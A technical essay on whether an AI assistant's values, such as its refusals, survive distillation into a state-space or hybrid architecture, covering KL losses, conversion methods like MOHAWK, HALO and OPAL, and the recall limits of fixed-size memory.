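# Passing a Model's Values to a New Architecture by Distillation

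## What it means to distil a model into a different architecture

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The student can learn either from text that the teacher wrote or from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token. Developers mostly use distillation to make models smaller, cheaper or better at particular skills. It may also help a developer who trusts a model's values to keep them in a successor with a different architecture, meaning a different arrangement of the computations that process text.

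A model's "values" here are its dispositions, which are stable tendencies, detectable by tests, to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, such as refusing harmful requests. Developers build these up in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant with particular behaviour. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. A change of architecture challenges that claim, because the new model cannot reuse all of the old model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

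### Attention, fixed memory and hybrids

The teacher in the main case is a transformer. Some of a transformer's layers process each token separately, while its attention layers move information between tokens. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens to get scores, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The model stores the keys and values in memory in the KV cache, which grows with every token. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) argues that attention is both effective and inefficient because it "explicitly does not compress context at ...".

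A state-space model compresses. It has a memory of fixed size, the state, and updates it token by token. For Mamba-2, a design that Dao and Gu (2024) introduced in *Transformers are SSMs*, *ReplaySSM* (2026) gives the rule as

$$S_t = v_t k_t^\top + \alpha_t S_{t-1}.$$

Here $S_t$ is the state after token $t$, a table of numbers. The model multiplies the old table by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, adds the product of the new token's value $v_t$ and key $k_t$, and then multiplies the new table by the query $q_t$ to get the layer's output. The factor depends on the input, so the model can retain some information longer than other information. If the factor stayed at 0.99, a token's contribution would shrink to about 37% after 100 further tokens. Keys, values and queries play much the same roles as in attention, and Dao and Gu show that the two designs are closely related mathematically.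 But a state-space model adds all its entries into one table, where they overlap, while a transformer can access each entry separately.

A hybrid model mixes a few attention layers with many state-space or similar layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, in use in 2026, is one example. Its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), describes 88 layers, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the exact number of each type.

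| Layer type | Layers | What it does | Memory while generating text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 40 | Carries information along the text in a fixed-size state | 1,048,576 numbers per layer at any length |
| Mixture-of-experts | 40 | Transforms each token separately, using 22 of 512 small subnetworks ("experts") | None |
| Attention | 8 | Looks up any earlier token directly | 512 numbers per layer for every token |

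Because so few experts run at once, the model uses only 12.7 billion of its 120.6 billion weights for any one token. The 40 Mamba-2 layers have a fixed memory of about 42 million numbers in total. The eight attention layers add 4,096 numbers to their record for each token, so the record grows larger than the fixed memory after 10,240 tokens. At the model's limit of one million tokens, it is almost a hundred times as large. An ordinary transformer's record would pass 42 million numbers far sooner. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) calculates that one Mamba-2 layer's state is the same size as the record that a standard attention layer of the same width keeps for just 128 tokens. Nemotron's figure is 10,240 tokens because it has five Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, and because each attention layer stores two sets of keys and values, while a standard layer of that width would store 32.

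NVIDIA keeps some attention because pure state-space models can struggle with precise recall, and it calls the eight attention layers "anchors" in its report. Hybrid designs are no longer unusual. The larger Nemotron 3 Ultra has 48 Mamba-2, 48 mixture-of-experts and 12 attention layers, by Raschka's count, and Rasymas (2026) works with two hybrid Qwen models of 27 billion weights in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Super as a hybrid on 25 trillion tokens and then gave it its own post-training, so the model does not show that values can pass from one architecture to another.

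### Learning from text and learning from probabilities

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea of training a compact model on a larger model's predictions to work by Buciluă and colleagues in 2006. The name and the usual method come from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which observes that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. Given a picture of a BMW, a network assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a far larger one than to "carrot". These ratios show how the network generalises, and they are missing from the training data when a student learns only from the correct labels.

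Since many of these probabilities are close to zero, Hinton and colleagues divided the network's raw scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. At $T=2$, for example, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. On the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it also learned to match the large network's softened probabilities. Both were plain networks of the same type, so the experiment involved no change of architecture.

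A language model is a classifier too, with every token in its vocabulary as a class, and it makes a new classification at each position in the text. The standard loss for matching the teacher is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ the student's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) writes the loss in this order, teacher first, which makes it the forward KL. Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's lock, and the reply can begin with one of three tokens.

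| First token | Teacher $p$ | Student $q$ | $p \ln(p/q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.236 |
| "Why" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.000 |
| "Sure" | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.110 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.126 |

The loss is 0.126 and would be zero only if the two distributions were equal. Its slope with respect to each of the student's raw scores is $q_i - p_i$, so a training step raises the score of "Sorry", lowers that of "Sure" and leaves that of "Why" unchanged. If the student is instead trained only on text, and the teacher's sampled reply begins with "Sorry", the step lowers the score of "Why" as well as that of "Sure", although the teacher opens with "Why" one time in five. Over very many sampled replies, the two methods move the scores in the same direction on average. With few samples they do not, and a reply that the teacher gives once in a thousand times will be missing from 500 samples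 more often than not.

For values, rare replies can matter most, and the forward KL penalizes errors in them only lightly. Suppose the teacher begins its reply with "Sorry", "Why" and "Sure" with probabilities of 0.989, 0.010 and 0.001, and the student does so with probabilities of 0.949, 0.010 and 0.041. The student agrees to help 41 times as often as the teacher, yet the loss is only 0.037, less than a third of the loss in the table. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence that a disposition has survived.

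The signal a developer can use also depends on their access to the teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that training on text works even when the teacher is a black box, whereas matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's next-token distribution. Matching probabilities is also harder when the teacher and student divide text into different tokens, an obstacle that *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses.

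Distillation can be off-policy, where the student learns from text supplied by the teacher or a dataset, or on-policy, where the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. Hugging Face reports that many leading developers now use the on-policy form to merge several specialised teachers into one model. Those teachers are usually checkpoints of the same base model as the student, so the most common use at the frontier is distillation within one family, and its success is only weak evidence about how well distillation works across architectures.

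### Answers, dispositions and mechanisms

Hinton and colleagues suggested that people had been slow to explore distillation because they identified a network's knowledge with its weights. They proposed thinking of that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network with a different architecture could learn. Distillation across architectures would make little sense without this view, but the view doesn't specify exactly what a copy preserves.

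The least demanding goal of distillation is for the student to match the teacher's outputs on the training prompts, and even this is not always achieved. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguishes fidelity, a student's ability to match the teacher's predictions, from generalisation, its performance on unseen data of the same kind. In image classification, students often made quite different predictions from their teachers even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly. Adding generated images to the training set raised fidelity but lowered accuracy. Low fidelity can be harmless, or even welcome, when the goal is a good classifier, but it is harder to accept when the goal is to preserve the teacher's particular way of acting.

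A developer wants the student to learn the disposition behind the teacher's answers. Two students could both refuse every harmful request in the training set, one through a general tendency to refuse such requests and the other by reacting to certain words, but they would respond differently to a harmful request in unfamiliar wording. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers one possible account of such a tendency in its "persona selection model", in which a language model simulates a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI assistant behaves. On that account, a student that learned the character would act like the teacher on prompts it had never seen.

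Hinton and colleagues provided old evidence that students learn beyond their training examples. They removed every 3 from the digits they used for distillation. The student then misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias towards answering "3" was much too low. After they raised that bias by hand, it got 98.6% of the threes right. The student had therefore learned to tell a 3 from other digits without seeing examples, but had not learned how readily to answer "3". A disposition such as refusal likewise requires a model to recognise a harmful request and be ready enough to decline it. The experiment used small image networks of one type, so it is only an analogy for language models.

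Models with different architectures can do the same task through different internal mechanisms. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of several architectures from scratch to read 32 pairs of keys and values and then recall the value for one key. The best attention models gave the correct answer a probability of 100%, and the best Mamba model 90.3%. The researchers then corrupted the key in the input and restored the original internal signal at one position at a time. In the attention model, restoring it at the value token recovered the correct answer. In Mamba, this left the probability at about 5%, and only restoring the signal at the final query token recovered the answer. The attention model had joined key and value in one layer and looked up the pair in the next. Mamba did both in a single layer, using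 a small component that mixes neighbouring tokens to join key and value.

Two other studies found more similarity between the architectures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, broke the internal activity of transformers and Mamba models into interpretable features and found that most of them were similar. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, reports no systematic divergence between a Mamba model of 130 million weights and a transformer of 70 million. All three studies compare different architectures, but none involves distillation or measures values. Together they suggest that the two designs can represent similar things and still process them differently. For keeping values, a different mechanism is acceptable if the disposition is the same. However, the survey of on-policy distillation warns that agreement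 in tokens or internal features may miss differences that matter for safety.

### Where the student's weights come from

A developer can obtain a student for the new architecture in three ways.

Conversion copies most of the teacher's weights and replaces its attention layers. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned Pythia-1B, a transformer with about a billion weights, into a Mamba-like model with no attention, keeping the rest of each layer. Earlier attempts to distil directly between the two designs had often failed to preserve the teacher's performance, so they started the new layers from an approximation of the old ones. The student reached a perplexity of 14.01, against the teacher's 13.86 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The architecture did change, but the teacher had no assistant's values to pass on, and the tests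 covered only language ability.

**Built on another base model.** The student has already learned language from its own pretraining, and distillation replaces some or all of its post-training. Developers often do this with LoRA, which needs fewer resources than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small low-rank addition to frozen weights. For example, the company DeepSeek made its well-known DeepSeek-R1-Distill models by training Qwen and Llama models on reasoning text from its model R1. The teacher and students are all transformers, so only the model family changed. A student of this type also has its own tendencies, which the teacher's examples have to override.

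The student can be **trained from random weights**, as the small networks of Hinton and colleagues were. It then learns only from the teacher's outputs and any other training data, so for a modern language model the developer also has to pay for nearly a full pretraining run.

These differences affect how widely a result applies. If a converted student keeps its teacher's refusals, the copied weights may be the reason, and the same distillation data might have much less effect on a student built on another base model.

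### The order of the task

The developer of a converted student first has to work out which layers to replace, how to initialize the new ones, and how much training it takes to recover the teacher's abilities. The student's fixed-size memory is a further limit, because a student that has lost an instruction from early in a conversation cannot follow it, whatever its dispositions. The developer then chooses the prompts and decides whether to train the student on its own outputs (on-policy training) as well as on text the teacher wrote.

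Once the student is trained, the developer needs to find out which of the teacher's dispositions it has acquired. The student may learn some from ordinary responses. It may acquire others through subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that have no meaningful connection with it, and here it matters whether the two models share a base. Resistance to adversarial inputs has to be measured separately, using the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. Later training for new capabilities can weaken the dispositions the student did acquire. The developer also has to weigh distillation against repeating the teacher's alignment training on the new model. Either way, it needs tests that can distinguish a disposition from memorised answers.

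## Converting a transformer into a state-space or hybrid model

A conversion can copy the transformer's MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each token separately, unchanged because they do the same job in a state-space model. It can also copy the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the output layer, which turns vectors into next-token probabilities. The hard part is building a state-space layer that does roughly what the attention layer did. The two layers are mathematically similar enough that the new one can reuse many of the attention weights.

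### From attention to a recurrence

For the token at position $t$, softmax attention computes

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i\le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_i)\, v_i}{\sum_{j\le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j)},$$

leaving out a constant that scales the scores. The exponential ties each query to each key, so the model cannot add up the earlier tokens before it knows the query, and it has to keep every key and value. Linear attention removes the tie. It replaces $\exp(q^\top k)$ with $\phi(q)^\top\phi(k)$, where $\phi$, the feature map, is a function that turns one vector into another. The query then moves outside the sum:

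$$o_t = \frac{S_t\,\phi(q_t)}{\sum_{j\le t}\phi(k_j)^\top\phi(q_t)}, \qquad S_t = \sum_{i\le t} v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top = S_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top.$$

The update of $S_t$ is the Mamba-2 rule with $\alpha_t$ fixed at 1, so earlier contributions to the state do not decay. Papers on state-space models use other letters for the same quantities.

| Attention | State-space model | Role |
|---|---|---|
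| Key $k_t$ | $B_t$ | Determines where in the state the token's content goes |
| Query $q_t$ | $C_t$ | Determines what the layer reads from the state |
| Value $v_t$ | $x_t$ | The content itself |
| No counterpart | $A_t$ (in Mamba-2, $\alpha_t$) | Determines how fast older content fades |

The quality of the approximation depends on $\phi$. Suppose a query has a score of 5 with one earlier token and a score of 1 with each of nine others. Softmax attention gives the first token 86% of the weight. If $\phi$ leaves its input unchanged, that token gets only 5/14, or 36%, and the other nine get most of the weight. Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) report in *The Mamba in the Llama* that simply dropping the softmax gives poor results. A feature map can reproduce the exponential exactly, but its output is infinitely long because the exponential is the infinite sum $1 + z + z^2/2 + \dots$. For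 keys of 64 numbers, the squared term alone needs 4,096 features.

### From Pythia to Mamba, step by step

Moudgil and colleagues learn the feature map from the teacher. The map is a one-layer network, $\phi(x) = \sigma(Wx+b)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and its form comes from an earlier method, Hedgehog. In the first stage of their conversion, they replace each attention layer of Pythia-1B with linear attention and copy and freeze everything else. They then train only $W$ and $b$ on one billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, so that each layer's output points in the same direction as the teacher's.

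The second stage turns linear attention into a Mamba-2 layer. The researchers set $B_t = \phi(k_t)$, $C_t = \phi(q_t)$, $x_t = v_t$ and $\alpha_t = 1$. They append a 1 to every value vector so that the state also accumulates the total needed for the division in the formula above. A Mamba-2 layer also has a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens and a gate that multiplies the output. Both start with settings that leave the signal unchanged. The student therefore begins the second stage computing exactly what it computed at the end of the first, and training can then change these settings to make use of the new parts.

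Mamba computes the fading factor as $\exp(-\lambda\Delta)$, which equals 1 only if the decay rate $\lambda$ is zero. But Mamba stores the logarithm of $\lambda$, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which training could hardly change. The researchers therefore multiply $\lambda$ by a separate number that starts at zero and can grow. In the paper's first version, an implementation error kept the decay gates from training properly. For the second version, the researchers fixed the error, moved from Mamba-1 to Mamba-2 and reran every experiment, so the new results replace the old ones.

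The second stage trains the whole student except its embeddings on another nine billion tokens from the web pages. It uses ordinary next-token prediction loss, without the teacher. Nine tenths of the training is therefore not distillation, although the student starts from the teacher's weights.

The student needed both stages to reach a perplexity of 14.01, against the teacher's 13.86. Using all ten billion tokens in the first stage gave a perplexity of 25.71, and using them all in the second gave 15.74. Distilling directly into an ordinary Mamba model gave more than 100. The student did less well on tests of recall. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from the teacher's 42.07% to the student's 32.74%. That word appears earlier in about 80% of the passages, so it helps to look back, which is harder with a fixed-size memory. Accuracy also fell on BoolQ, a set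 of yes-or-no questions, from 60.82% to 55.38%.

A perplexity close to the teacher's is probably weaker evidence of a faithful copy than it looks. When the researchers converted a Pythia model of 160 million weights, the student's perplexity was 24.18, much better than the teacher's 39.38, yet it scored only 16.03% on Lambada against the teacher's 22.38%. A student that beats its teacher by so much is not imitating it closely. The student's perplexity was probably better because the test text came from OpenWebText, the same collection it was trained on, and it had adapted to that collection more than the teacher had.

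### What other methods copy, freeze and match

MOHAWK, by Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, keeps the teacher involved throughout. It treats an attention layer and a state-space layer as two ways of filling in a mixing matrix $M$, whose entry $M_{ij}$ gives the weight of token $j$ in the output for token $i$. In attention this entry is the softmax weight. In Mamba-2 it is

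$$M_{ij} = (\alpha_i\,\alpha_{i-1}\cdots\alpha_{j+1})\; C_i^\top B_j.$$

The conversion has three stages:

1. Each new layer learns to reproduce the teacher's mixing matrix, by minimising $\|M_{\text{teacher}} - M_{\text{student}}\|_F$, the square root of the summed squared differences between entries.
2. The whole block around the new layer learns to reproduce the output of the teacher's attention block. In both of these stages every layer receives its input from the teacher, so errors in one layer do not reach the next.
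3. The student receives the teacher's remaining weights, including the MLPs and embeddings, and trains as a complete model to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

Bick and colleagues applied this to Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion weights, using 80 million, 160 million and 2.76 billion tokens of web text for the three stages. This produced Phi-Mamba, which has no attention and averaged 62.6% on six language and commonsense tests, compared with the teacher's 64.9%. A hybrid that kept four of the 24 attention layers averaged 66.0% on five of those tests, compared with the teacher's 67.2%. With a fixed budget of five billion tokens, the last stage alone gave 54.5%, the last two gave 62.3% and all three gave 62.7%.

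As a control, the researchers also converted Phi-1.5 into another Phi-1.5 whose attention layers started from random weights, and with all three stages it recovered the teacher's 64.9%. The architecture did not change in that experiment, so the Mamba version's gap of about two points is a rough estimate of how much switching to the new architecture lowers the score. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) uses MOHAWK's stages to build the state-space layers of a hybrid.

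Wang, Paliotta and colleagues skip matching individual layers and copy the weights that produce queries, keys and values directly into the parts of a Mamba layer that produce $C$, $B$ and $x$. They add new weights to control how quickly the state fades and to enlarge it. They replace half the attention layers and distil, then continue replacing and distilling until only a quarter remain. They freeze the MLPs because they assume these hold most of the teacher's knowledge.

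The teachers are Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are already fine-tuned and aligned, and the training is meant to distil those two steps in particular. The student first learns from the teacher's replies to a set of instructions, with a loss that combines the likelihood of each reply with the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities. It then goes through a round of preference training. The best student scored 7.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, in which another model grades conversations, and the paper describes the student's results in chat tests as comparable to the original transformer's.

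LoLCATs requires the least training of these methods. *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025) describes it as building on Hedgehog by adding LoRA fine-tuning and a mixture of linear and softmax attention. According to *LoLCATs* (2024), 40 million tokens of Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers, are enough to convert models such as Llama 3.2 1B, and a converted Phi-1.5 outperforms both the pure and the hybrid Phi-Mamba. These results come from tests of general ability. Training on Alpaca has a drawback for passing on values, because its answers may differ from what the teacher would have written.

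The attention-bridge method copies no weights. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Bridge*, start the student from random weights. A small network translates the student's $B$ and $C$ into the teacher's key and query space, where the loss compares them:

$$\|\phi_B(B)-K\|^2 + \|\phi_C(C)-Q\|^2.$$

The student then trains on the teacher's output probabilities, and the developer discards the small network. The teacher and student can have different sizes, because the translation handles differences in width and a proportional rule pairs up the layers. Most of the tests used images. With 1% of the ImageNet training data, a small vision Mamba reached 27.8% accuracy, compared with 20.4% when it learned only from the teacher's outputs. The main language experiment distilled DistilGPT2 into a Phi-Mamba, so again the teacher had no assistant dispositions to pass on.

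| Method | Copied from the teacher | Frozen | What the student matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moudgil and colleagues | Everything except the softmax | At first all but the feature map, later only the embeddings | Layer outputs, then the dataset's own next tokens |
| MOHAWK (Bick and colleagues) | Everything outside the mixing layers | Optionally the MLPs | Mixing matrices, block outputs, then next-token probabilities |
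| *The Mamba in the Llama* | Everything, with queries, keys and values becoming $C$, $B$ and $x$ | MLPs | The teacher's replies and next-token probabilities |
| *LoLCATs* | Nearly everything | The original weights, beneath LoRA additions | Attention, then the dataset's answers |
| *Attention Bridge* | Nothing | Nothing | Keys and queries, then output probabilities |

### Converting Qwen3 into a hybrid

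In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3 transformers of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights into hybrids called HypeNet. Their procedure, HALO, starts by copying the query, key, value and output weights of every attention layer into a new linear-attention layer. Qwen3 shares each set of keys and values among several attention heads to shrink the KV cache. A linear layer has no KV cache, so the researchers gave each head its own copy. For Mamba-2, the paper gives the same correspondence as above, except that the key becomes $B_t$ multiplied by Mamba's step size $\Delta_t$. The final models use Lightning Attention, a simpler layer whose memory fades at a rate that does not depend on the input, because it performed best on long texts.

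Each new layer then learns, separately, to reproduce the output of the attention layer it may replace. This takes 320 million tokens. Next the researchers decide which attention layers to keep. They swap in one new layer at a time and measure the resulting model's recall $R$ and commonsense ability $C$ (here a test score, not the state-space quantity). The score for layer $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{\max_j R_j - R_i}{\max_j C_j - C_i + \epsilon},$$

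where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A layer scores high if replacing it damages recall a lot and commonsense little, and the quarter of layers with the highest scores keep their attention. With the same number of attention layers spread evenly through the 1.7-billion model, accuracy at finding a planted sentence in a text of 8,000 tokens was 78.1%, compared with 94.9% for the chosen layers. Neither $R$ nor $C$ says anything about dispositions. A developer concerned with values could rank layers by how far refusals fall when each one is replaced, but HALO does not do this.

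The complete hybrid then trains on a billion tokens to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher, and on another billion from longer texts. The text all comes from FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages. Qwen3 tracks the position of tokens by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. HypeNet keeps this rotation in the new linear layers but drops it from the remaining attention layers, which helps the model handle texts longer than those it trained on. The student is about 10% larger than its teacher because each head in the linear layers has its own key and value weights and the layers' outputs have added gates. The whole conversion of the 1.7-billion-parameter model took 91 hours on one A800 graphics processor.

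| Test | Qwen3-1.7B (teacher) | HypeNet-2B (student) |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense and language tests, average | 58.5 | 55.9 |
| Finding a planted sentence, 8,000 tokens | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| The same, 128,000 tokens | 38.6 | 79.9 |
| The same, 256,000 tokens | 18.4 | 74.3 |

Qwen3 has already been post-trained as an assistant, and converting it to a different architecture puts that training at risk. In their limitations section, Chen and colleagues write that the instruction following and alignment the teacher gained from post-training "may be diminished by our conversion process", because the training text resembles pretraining data. They call this "a common shortcoming of all existing distillation methods" for hybrids, and regard how to recover the lost capabilities efficiently as an open question.

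### What becomes of post-training

The paper doesn't test the warning in that passage, since its tests cover commonsense, language and retrieval. The warning is also a little too sweeping, because Wang, Paliotta and colleagues distilled assistants on instructions and reported good chat scores. But there is now some direct evidence that conversion can destroy what post-training added.

In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested published conversions of several assistants on mathematics problems that require a written solution. They also converted two models with their own method, OPAL. OPAL keeps every fourth attention layer, trains the student to match the teacher on a fixed text collection much as HALO does, and then has the teacher score text that the student writes.

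| Teacher | Student | Teacher's average | Student's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | QRWKV6-7B-Instruct | 49.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llamba-3B | 30.5 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Zebra-Llama-8B | 36.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, without extended reasoning | HypeNet-5B | 58.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, with extended reasoning | OPAL-Qwen3 | 81.1 | 67.6 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | OPAL-MiMo | 77.3 | 72.2 |

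HypeNet did worst relative to its teacher. The smaller HypeNet-2B comes within three points of its teacher in Chen and colleagues' commonsense tests, but averages 1.8 in mathematics against the teacher's 45.5. Most commonsense tests only check which of several given endings the model rates most likely, while a mathematics problem requires the model to write hundreds of tokens, and each mistake enters its compressed memory and affects what follows. Raje and colleagues observed converted students sliding into repetition or unrelated prose. A student in that state has lost its skill at mathematics and also cannot refuse a request as its teacher would, even if the weights that once produced the refusal are still there.

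The OPAL students show that this loss is not inevitable. They trained on three billion tokens, two billion of which they generated themselves in the last stage, and kept 83% and 93% of their teachers' mathematics scores. The prompts for that stage included general instructions as well as mathematics. This is the best evidence so far that behaviour from post-training can survive a real change of architecture. But mathematical reasoning is a capability, and a student could recover it without learning to decline the same requests as its teacher.

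A much smaller architectural change gave a more encouraging result. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) converted three versions of the transformer Orion-14B, two of them chat models, to the standard Llama layout. Only the normalisation layers, which keep the size of the internal signals steady, worked differently afterwards. This change alone cut one model's average on six standard tests from 60.83 to 31.19. Training it to match the original's raw output scores on 123 million tokens of generic text brought the average back to 60.53. The converted models could still hold conversations of several turns, though the training text contained none. They remained transformers with all their attention weights, so the result is only an upper bound on what generic text might achieve when converting a transformer into a state-space or hybrid model.

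### Base model or assistant, web text or dialogue

A developer who trusts an assistant usually has the base model it came from, and can convert either. Bick et al. and Moudgil et al. both worked with base models. Converting the base model only has to preserve language and knowledge, and web text is suitable data because the teacher learned from similar text. But the developer then has to add the assistant's dispositions, by repeating the post-training or by distilling from the old assistant.

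If the developer converts the assistant instead, the student starts with most of the weights that post-training shaped, but training to repair the new layers may disturb those weights. The choice of data matters more here, because the loss constrains the student only in the contexts it trains on. Web pages very rarely contain a chat in which a user asks an assistant for something harmful, so a student could match the teacher perfectly on every page of FineWeb-Edu and still answer such a request differently. Training on dialogue teaches the student to match the teacher in conversations, where the teacher's dispositions show. However, dialogue covers a narrower range of language, and someone has to choose the prompts.

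The training target also matters. Next-token prediction on a web page trains the student to predict what the page's author wrote, whereas minimising the KL divergence on the same page trains it to match the assistant's predictions. When Yang and colleagues compared similar options on their modified transformer, continued next-token training recovered an average score of 57.77, almost three points less than matching the original model's outputs. The gap was eight points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

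*Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026), a conversion method from Amazon, turned Qwen3 transformers of 8 to 32 billion weights into hybrids through a short phase of layer matching, followed by next-token training on new post-training data. The best 32-billion-weight reasoning hybrid beat its source transformer by 3.8 points on average. But the source transformer scored within about 1% of the hybrid when given the same new post-training, so the improvement came mostly from the new data, not the architecture. This matters to a developer who wants to keep the old assistant's behaviour, because the new data may influence the hybrid as much as the teacher does.

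On this evidence, the most promising plan is to convert the finished assistant, repair the new layers by training on web text with a KL loss, and then train on dialogue with targets from the teacher. Raje and colleagues follow roughly this order, though much of their later data consists of mathematics problems. Nobody appears to have compared values across the four combinations of starting model (base or assistant) and training data (web text or dialogue).

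There also appears to be no published test of refusals in a model converted from a transformer to a state-space or hybrid design. The closest evidence comes from weight transplants between models with the same architecture. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, in both pairs of models tested, replacing a model's MLP weights with those of a safety-trained counterpart restored far more refusals than replacing its attention weights did. The most effective single group of MLPs was in layers 8 to 11. The same transplant could also transfer the counterpart's tendency to refuse harmless requests.

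Most conversions copy the MLPs and discard the attention, which gives some reason to expect refusals to survive, whether or not copied weights also carry hidden traits. But an MLP can only respond to the signals it receives, and after conversion many of those signals come from new layers. Most of the methods described here then train the MLPs with the rest of the student. Freezing the MLPs, as Wang, Paliotta and colleagues did, keeps the copied weights unchanged but does not guarantee that the new layers will pass on the signals that used to trigger a refusal.

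## What a student with fixed memory cannot recall, and how that affects following instructions

An assistant's behaviour often depends on text it read much earlier. A company may write in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, that the assistant must not quote prices. A user may mention in her first message that she is twelve. A state-space student has to fit whatever it will later need from such text into a state of fixed size.

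### How much a state can hold

Suppose a model reads $n$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ and then has to repeat them. There are $V^n$ possible texts, and a state of $B$ bits has at most $2^B$ settings. After reading, the model has only its state to work from. If two texts leave it in the same state, it gives the same answer to both and gets at least one wrong. To copy every text, it needs at least as many settings as there are texts:

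$$2^B \ge V^n, \qquad\text{or}\qquad B \ge n\log_2 V.$$

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) proves that a model with a $B$-bit state can correctly copy a random text of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$ with probability at most $2^B/V^n$. When the state has fewer than the $n\log_2 V$ bits needed to store the text, each missing bit halves this maximum, so a state ten bits too small has less than one chance in a thousand of success.

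The largest model in Gu and Dao's original Mamba series has 2.8 billion weights. Its state has 16 numbers for each of 5,120 channels in each of 64 layers, or about 5.2 million numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 84 million bits. A token from the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so the bound would let the model copy 5.4 million random tokens. In practice, the model falls short of this by a factor of more than ten thousand. Jelassi and colleagues gave Mamba models of up to this size passages of web text with the words shuffled, and none copied a passage of 300 tokens without error. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) proves a similar bound for looking up values by their keys, and the models in its experiments recalled less than that bound allows.

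At ordinary lengths, a state-space model usually fails long before its memory is full, because it has not learned to store and find the right information. More training might help, but *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that layers with a fixed-size memory learn recall far more slowly than attention does. It predicts that even much longer training is unlikely to let them replace attention over more than a few thousand tokens.

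A memory that overflows loses detail gradually. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) considers a model that stores $N$ unrelated items of $b$ bits each in a memory of $B$ bits and is told only afterwards which one it needs. If the items take up $x = Nb/B$ times the available space, and $x$ is more than 1, the model loses at least $b(1-1/x)$ bits of the needed item on average. With twice as much material as space, it loses at least half of the item on average. It may still retain the general subject of the text.

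### The origin of the finding

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights on the same text. Some used attention. Most of the others used gated convolutions, an older alternative to attention that combines tokens using filters that don't change with the input. The best gated convolution had a perplexity up to 2.1 points worse than attention.

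To find the source of the gap, the researchers picked out tokens that complete a rare pair already seen in the same text. If a passage says that "Hakuna Matata" means "no worries" and later repeats "Hakuna Matata means no", the next word, "worries", is such a token. Predicting it takes associative recall, the ability to retrieve something from what it appeared with earlier. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap. An attention model with 70 million weights predicted them better than a convolution model with 1.4 billion. A distilled student could therefore be much worse at recall than its teacher while its average loss is only slightly higher.

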